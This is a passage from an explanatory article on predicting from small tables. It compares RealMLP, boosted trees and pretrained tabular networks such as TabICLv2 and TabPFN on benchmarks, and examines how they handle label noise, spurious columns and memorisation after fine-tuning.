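On small tables, RealMLP leads LightGBM by 94 rating points, which corresponds to winning on about 63% of tables. RealMLP's 95% confidence interval is 1437 to 1545, just above LightGBM's interval of 1357 to 1425. Boosted trees are therefore no longer the best choice for small tables, even among models trained from scratch. But the ratings don't show how large the gains in accuracy are, and they can't be compared directly with the 2025 ratings because the set of competing models has changed.

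RealMLP also needs much more computing time to achieve its lead. Tuning and combining RealMLP networks takes 2,951 seconds per 1,000 rows on a GPU, compared with 417 seconds for LightGBM on an ordinary processor. On the bank's table, that would be about half an hour for RealMLP and four minutes for LightGBM.

TabArena leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows, so its small tables are larger than many of those on which memorisation is most worrying. It also uses only tables suited to a random split, so it can't show whether a network relies on a column like the bank's branch, whose pattern changes after training. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a benchmark that adds tables split by time or group, where such failures could appear.

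*TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles of dense networks with less compute. It trains 64 networks with random settings at the same time. After each epoch, it uses the validation rows to choose up to 32 saved networks whose average predicts best. On TabArena, it outperformed every other model on default settings except pretrained ones.

On 17 mostly larger tables, Gorishniy and colleagues also tested a version in which all the networks shared the same carefully tuned settings. Its average rank was slightly better, at 1.4 compared with 1.6, but it took 65.5 hours instead of 2.4. Random settings therefore did nearly as well as a long search once many networks were averaged. However, TabPack uses the same validation rows to choose its networks and to decide when to stop, and Gorishniy and colleagues warn that it may overfit those rows when there are few of them.

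## Pretrained networks that read a whole table without being trained on it

The networks and boosted trees described so far learn only from the table at hand. Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN and TabICL are the best known, are trained beforehand, mostly on artificial tables. To use one, the bank would supply its 600 labelled loans and the new loans together as input. The network would then output a probability of default for each new loan without changing any of its weights.

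### One network for every table

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe in *TabICLv2* how they built the second version of TabICL. To generate each artificial table, their program draws a random graph of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and combines them at each point with a random function, such as a linear formula, a small neural network or a set of decision trees. Some points supply the columns and one supplies the label. The columns include only some of the numbers at each point, and the rest act as noise. The program discards a table if its columns and label have no common ancestor in the graph, or if a simple tree model can't predict the label better than a constant.

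The program also splits each table into training rows and test rows. The network receives the training rows with their labels and the test rows without them, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

average over tables of −log q(test label | test row, training rows)

where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. TabICLv2 went through about 35 million tables in this way, which took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one H100 graphics processor.

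The network is a transformer, the design behind language models. Its main operation is attention, which updates each element with a weighted average of other elements, with weights that depend on the elements' contents. TabICLv2 applies attention first within each column, then across the columns of each row, to produce one list of numbers per row. In the last stage, it uses attention to update the lists for the test rows with information from the training rows.

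### Assumptions in place of training

This design prevents the usual form of memorisation, in which training changes the weights until the network reproduces every label. TabICLv2 has about 28 million weights, or 47,000 per loan, but the loans do not change any of them. The first stage of pretraining alone used about 33 billion artificial rows, more than a thousand per weight. The pretraining loss is also computed only on the test rows, so copying noise from the training labels increases the loss.

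*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* suggests a similar reason why TabPFN resists useless columns. A chance pattern in one artificial table does not hold in the next, so a network that relied on such patterns would have a higher loss across the tables. This remains a hypothesis, because testing it would require pretraining similar networks on different kinds of artificial table.

The artificial tables also determine how much a single row affects the network's predictions. An ideal network would output the exact probability of each label, assuming that the user's table came from the same generator as the artificial ones. Suppose the bank's only loan to an oyster farm defaulted, and no other loan gives any information about oyster farms. If default rates in the artificial tables were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the right probability of default for the next oyster farm would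 be about 67%. If most kinds of borrower in those tables almost always defaulted or almost always repaid, it could be 92%. In a dense network, weight decay or early stopping would influence how much a single row affects predictions.

These assumptions strongly affect performance. When Qu and colleagues pretrained the new network on the artificial tables designed for its predecessor, it did worse than the predecessor, and its loss on real validation tables rose during the second half of pretraining. The network seems to have overfitted the generator rather than any one table. Even the final version may do poorly on tables unlike the artificial ones used to pretrain it. On TabArena, it beat the automatic program AutoGluon in 57% of comparisons but had a worse average rank (4.82 against 3.88). Qu and colleagues think such tables explain the worse rank.

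A single training row can still control a prediction. As Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, explain, the last step of TabPFN-3 compares the new row with every training row and looks up their labels. In simplified form,

predicted probabilities = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of training row i, written as a 1 for its class and 0 for the others. The weights aᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the training rows whose internal representations best match the new row. If the weight is spread evenly over 40 similar loans, one wrong label shifts the prediction by 2.5 percentage points. If almost all of it falls on one loan, the network copies that loan's label. Such a loan could have a high score on Feldman's measure of memorisation, although the network's weights never changed.

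Qu and colleagues tested something close to this on an artificial table with two columns. The training rows formed four clusters of one class, plus a single row of another class some distance away. TabICLv2, which uses a form of attention that adapts to the size of the table, classified all 20 test points near the lone row correctly, even with 15,000 rows in the four clusters. A version without this adaptation failed at that size. This ability is useful for the rare but correct rows in Feldman's theory. But if the lone row had been mislabelled, the network would presumably have got all 20 points wrong.

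### Random labels and duplicate columns

To test resistance to label noise, Qu and colleagues took six two-class tables from TabArena on which models normally do very well, and replaced up to 50% of the training labels with random ones. If a random label is equally likely to be either class, about half of the replacements are still correct, so at most about 25% of the labels are wrong. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN with extra training on real tables, tended to lose less performance than tree-based models, including an early-stopped ensemble of CatBoost models. Qu and colleagues give the results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

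*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* flipped up to 35% of the labels in an artificial table with 6,000 training rows and 16 columns, only two of them informative. TabPFN's AUC did not fall. The paper's baseline, with 1,500 rows, eight columns and clean labels, had an AUC of 0.974.

In another test, the table had 512 columns, of which between 1 and 128 were nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. The AUC again stayed high, but some of the network's attention moved to the transformed columns, and sometimes an informative column was no longer among the two that received the most attention. The network can therefore predict well with redundant columns even when its attention is a poor guide to which columns matter.

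The study included no other models, and its label-noise test was fairly easy. Suppose 91 of the 6,000 training rows closely resemble a new row and share its true label. With 35% of labels flipped, a majority vote among them would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. A table of 600 rows would have about nine such neighbours, and their vote would be wrong 17% of the time. Simple averaging might therefore also have passed the test, and the result is little evidence of how well TabPFN would predict with that much noise in the bank's table.

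### Predicting from 16 rows

Qu and colleagues also cut 101 two-class tables and 119 regression tables down to 16 training rows each. All the models used default settings, and a lower rank is better:

| Model | Average rank, classification | Average rank, regression |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| TabICLv2 | 4.11 | 5.02 |
| Extra trees | 4.49 | 5.52 |
| Random forest | 4.91 | 6.22 |
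| RealMLP | 6.00 | 5.21 |
| LightGBM | 6.07 | 7.89 |
| XGBoost | 6.57 | 7.45 |
| CatBoost | 6.76 | 8.61 |
| TabM | 6.96 | 7.13 |

Extra trees are a variant of random forests with more randomness in their splits. TabICLv2 came second even though its pretraining used only tables with at least about 300 training rows. The boosted trees and the networks trained from scratch had to set aside some of the 16 rows for early stopping, which may partly explain their poor results.

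A model can rank well on tables of this size and still predict poorly. On nine classification tables, TabICLv2 averaged 58.6% accuracy with 16 training rows and 65.9% with 64. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that received the rows as text, averaged 54.1% and 60.6%. With eight rows, the language model was slightly ahead, at 53.6% against 51.5%.

### Real errors are rarely random

Random label flips are a convenient test, but they are easier to resist than many real errors. If half of the labels are replaced with coin flips, a loan with a 40% risk of default has a 45% chance of being recorded as a default, and a loan with a 20% risk has a 35% chance. The order of the two loans stays the same, so a model with enough data can learn to rank loans perfectly from the corrupted labels, and AUC measures only this ranking.

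By contrast, if a branch records 30% of its repaid loans as defaults, a loan with a 20% risk of default has a 44% chance of being recorded as one, so it looks riskier than a loan with a 40% risk at another branch. More rows would make the false pattern clearer, and no model could detect the mistake from the table alone. Random flips also fall mostly on typical rows, where the labels of similar rows can outweigh them. But Feldman noted that real errors tend to fall on atypical rows.

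Neither label-noise test covered extreme values. A newer version of TabPFN has a partial safeguard against them, which its developer, Prior Labs, describes in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The network receives both the rescaled value and its rank among the training values in that column. An income mistyped as 50 million then ranks just above the highest real income, and the ranks of the other incomes stay evenly spread. The outlier keeps some influence through its rescaled value.

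For naturally noisy data, the best evidence comes from crowd monitoring. AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie (2026), in *When Does Small Data Work?*, predicted whether a crowd's density was low, medium or high from the speed and direction of the people in it. Their measure was macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight and rewards a model both for finding the members of a class and for avoiding false alarms. On clean data from laboratory experiments, TabPFN-3 beat tuned CatBoost:

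| Labelled rows | TabPFN-3 | Tuned CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.615 |
| 256 | 0.665 | 0.637 |

The advantage disappeared on recordings from a festival in Lyon. Averaged over the small training sets, TabPFN-3 scored 0.466 and the best tuned conventional model scored 0.469. Elsewhere, AlOtaibi and colleagues report a 0.001 lead for TabPFN-3, but either difference is effectively a tie.

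AlOtaibi and colleagues calculated the labels from measured density, and speed and direction may reveal little about density in a festival crowd. Good models tend to score alike when there is less to learn, so this result does not show that TabPFN-3 memorised the noise. The check with shuffled labels supports this explanation, because using real labels instead raised macro-F1 from 0.30 to 0.65 on the laboratory data, but only from 0.31 to 0.45 in Lyon.

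The pretrained models did lose clearly on another task, recognising the type of crowd flow in the laboratory data. With all the training data, tuned CatBoost beat the three pretrained models by 0.022 to 0.096. But that task had up to 30,000 rows, far more than a small table. With 16 to 256 rows, TabPFN-3 and CatBoost did not differ significantly.

### Spurious columns and missing groups

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested directly whether TabPFN relies on a spurious column. They added a column that averaged 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class in training. In the test data, they changed the positive average to −1. These are the accuracies after the change:

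| Table | Rows | TabPFN | Random forest | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 87% | 68% | 54% |
| Bank customers | 5,000 | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| Law students | 21,000 | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| Adult census | 48,000 | 75% | 77% | 74% |

TabPFN appears far more robust than the dense network on the smallest table, but its score collapsed on the law student table. The change misleads a model only about positive rows, so it does the most harm where most rows are positive. That probably explains the law result, since most of the students passed their exam. In the census table, a model could score about 76% by always predicting the negative class, so the results there don't distinguish robust models from useless ones.

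The heart result has a different problem, which is that some test patients may also have been among the training rows. Without the spurious column, TabPFN scored 96% on this table and a fine-tuned version scored 99%, whereas good models usually classify about 85% of held-out patients correctly. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues report using samples of 500 rows, although the heart table has only 303, so some patients must have appeared more than once. If test patients were repeated in the training rows here, TabPFN could have matched them by their other columns and copied their labels, which would make memorisation look like resistance to the spurious column. The experiment needs repeating with no patient in both the training and test rows.

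Liu and colleagues also removed 70% of the training rows from certain groups, such as women who worked long hours in the census table. With 500 training rows, this lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 86% to 81% and the dense network's from 88% to 82%. Differences in error rates between demographic groups grew for both networks. Pretraining therefore did little to make up for the missing rows. Liu and colleagues do not report worst-group error, and no published test seems to measure how pretrained networks treat the memorised exceptions to a spurious pattern.

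In a simulation by Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, TabPFN relied heavily on spurious columns. Each simulated patient had three columns of genuine health signals, three columns affected by the hospital's equipment and four of noise. The equipment columns had no effect on recovery, but they correlated with it because both depended on unrecorded patient characteristics. To measure reliance, Vlontzos and colleagues replaced one set of columns at a time with values from another patient:

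reliance = (average change in prediction after replacing the equipment columns) / (average change after replacing the health columns)

A value above 1 means that the equipment columns affect predictions more than the health columns do. Adding training rows raised TabPFN's reliance from 3.1 to 4.9 when the spurious signal was strong, and lowered it from 0.9 to 0.6 when the signal was weak. One would expect this if the network learns whichever correlation dominates the table, which it can do without memorising individual rows.

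The weights of a pretrained network are fixed, so Vlontzos and colleagues changed the rows it receives. One method takes equal numbers of rows from each hospital. The other adds a copy of every row with the same label but with equipment values from a different hospital, which weakens their link with recovery. In the hardest setting, the results for TabPFN were:

| Training rows supplied | Reliance on equipment columns | RMSE at new hospitals |
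|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| Copies with swapped equipment values | 0.07 | 3.54 |

Swapping almost eliminated the reliance but did not improve the predictions. On measurements of real pancreas cells with an artificial spurious signal added, swapping raised the RMSE from 1.74 to 9.12, probably because the mixed rows resembled no real measurements. Taking equal numbers from each hospital seems the safer choice, though it requires data from at least two hospitals.

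### Memorisation after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on real tables, so a pretrained network can again store rows in its weights. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) looked for such rows in ConTextTab, a network pretrained on real tables. They fine-tuned it separately on ten tables, repeating the same combinations of rows for up to 500 epochs.

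Memorisation is hard to detect in such a network, because it may get a label right just by using the training rows in its input. Capano and Böhler therefore used inputs that did not reveal the right label. To test one loan, for example, they would enter two copies of it as training rows, one labelled "repaid" and the other "defaulted", and ask for the label of a third copy. Any preference for the recorded label must then come from the weights. They also compared each answer with the original network's, because some labels are easy to guess without fine-tuning.

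Capano and Böhler found signs of memorisation on eight of the ten tables. The AUC for distinguishing fine-tuning rows from other rows reached 0.67. On a table of beer ratings, the test identified 49% of the fine-tuning rows while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a sign of memorisation and tried many settings, so a few of the weaker signals could be due to chance.

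Memorisation depended strongly on how the network was fine-tuned. It was detected in 12% of runs when each training step predicted 50 rows, but in only 1.8% when each step predicted 512. When the network was trained on several tables together with random combinations of rows, only one table still showed signs of memorisation, and only after more epochs than such networks normally get. The study concerns privacy and does not measure whether memorisation made predictions worse.

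Pretraining on real tables can also distort benchmarks. TabDPT, another network pretrained on real data, did much better on TabArena's regression tables than on its classification tables. Qu and colleagues suspect that some of the regression tables may have been in TabDPT's pretraining data. If so, part of TabDPT's score could reflect memorised answers. TabICLv2 avoids this risk because it was pretrained only on artificial tables.

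### Where the leading models stand

Pretrained networks now lead the benchmarks by a wide margin. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a technical report from September, gives these results for all of TabArena's tables:

| Model | Rating | Average gap to the best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1782 | 4.4% |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1762 | 7.9% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1650 | 9.6% |
| TabICLv2 | 1576 | 10.4% |
| RealMLP, ensemble of settings | 1486 | 13.2% |
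| LightGBM, ensemble of settings | 1411 | 15.3% |
| CatBoost, ensemble of settings | 1396 | 14.9% |
| Ordinary dense network, ensemble of settings | 1275 | 17.4% |

The first four models are pretrained and ran on default settings. The last column shows how much a model's error would have to fall, on average, to match the best model on each table. By these ratings, TabFM should beat the RealMLP ensemble on about 85% of tables and the ordinary dense network on about 95%. Setting up TabFM takes 39 seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with 49 minutes for tuning and combining RealMLP networks.

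The ranking of the best models changes quickly. *Thinking in Depth* (October 2026) also puts TabFM ahead of EXAONE-Tabular and both well ahead of RealMLP. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 beats TabFM by 84 rating points. A table in *TabAbax* (November 2026) gives a newer network, Kumo-Tabular, a rating of 1957, compared with 1742 for EXAONE-Tabular. Ratings from different reports aren't directly comparable, because they depend on which models are compared.

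Fewer results cover small tables alone. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 performed about equally well on the tables with fewer than 10,000 rows in TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. In the BCCO collection, where 128 of the 156 tables are small, TabFM had the best average rank, and all six pretrained networks ranked ahead of RealMLP and the boosted trees.

The lead is less secure when new rows come from a later period or a different group, such as another hospital. According to Prior Labs, earlier pretrained networks fell behind tuned conventional models on such tables in the BeyondArena benchmark. Ensembles of tuned dense networks still have the highest scores on these tables when very large ones are included. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competing model whether the data are split by time or by group, although for some of the grouped tables its input also included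 a column identifying each row's group.
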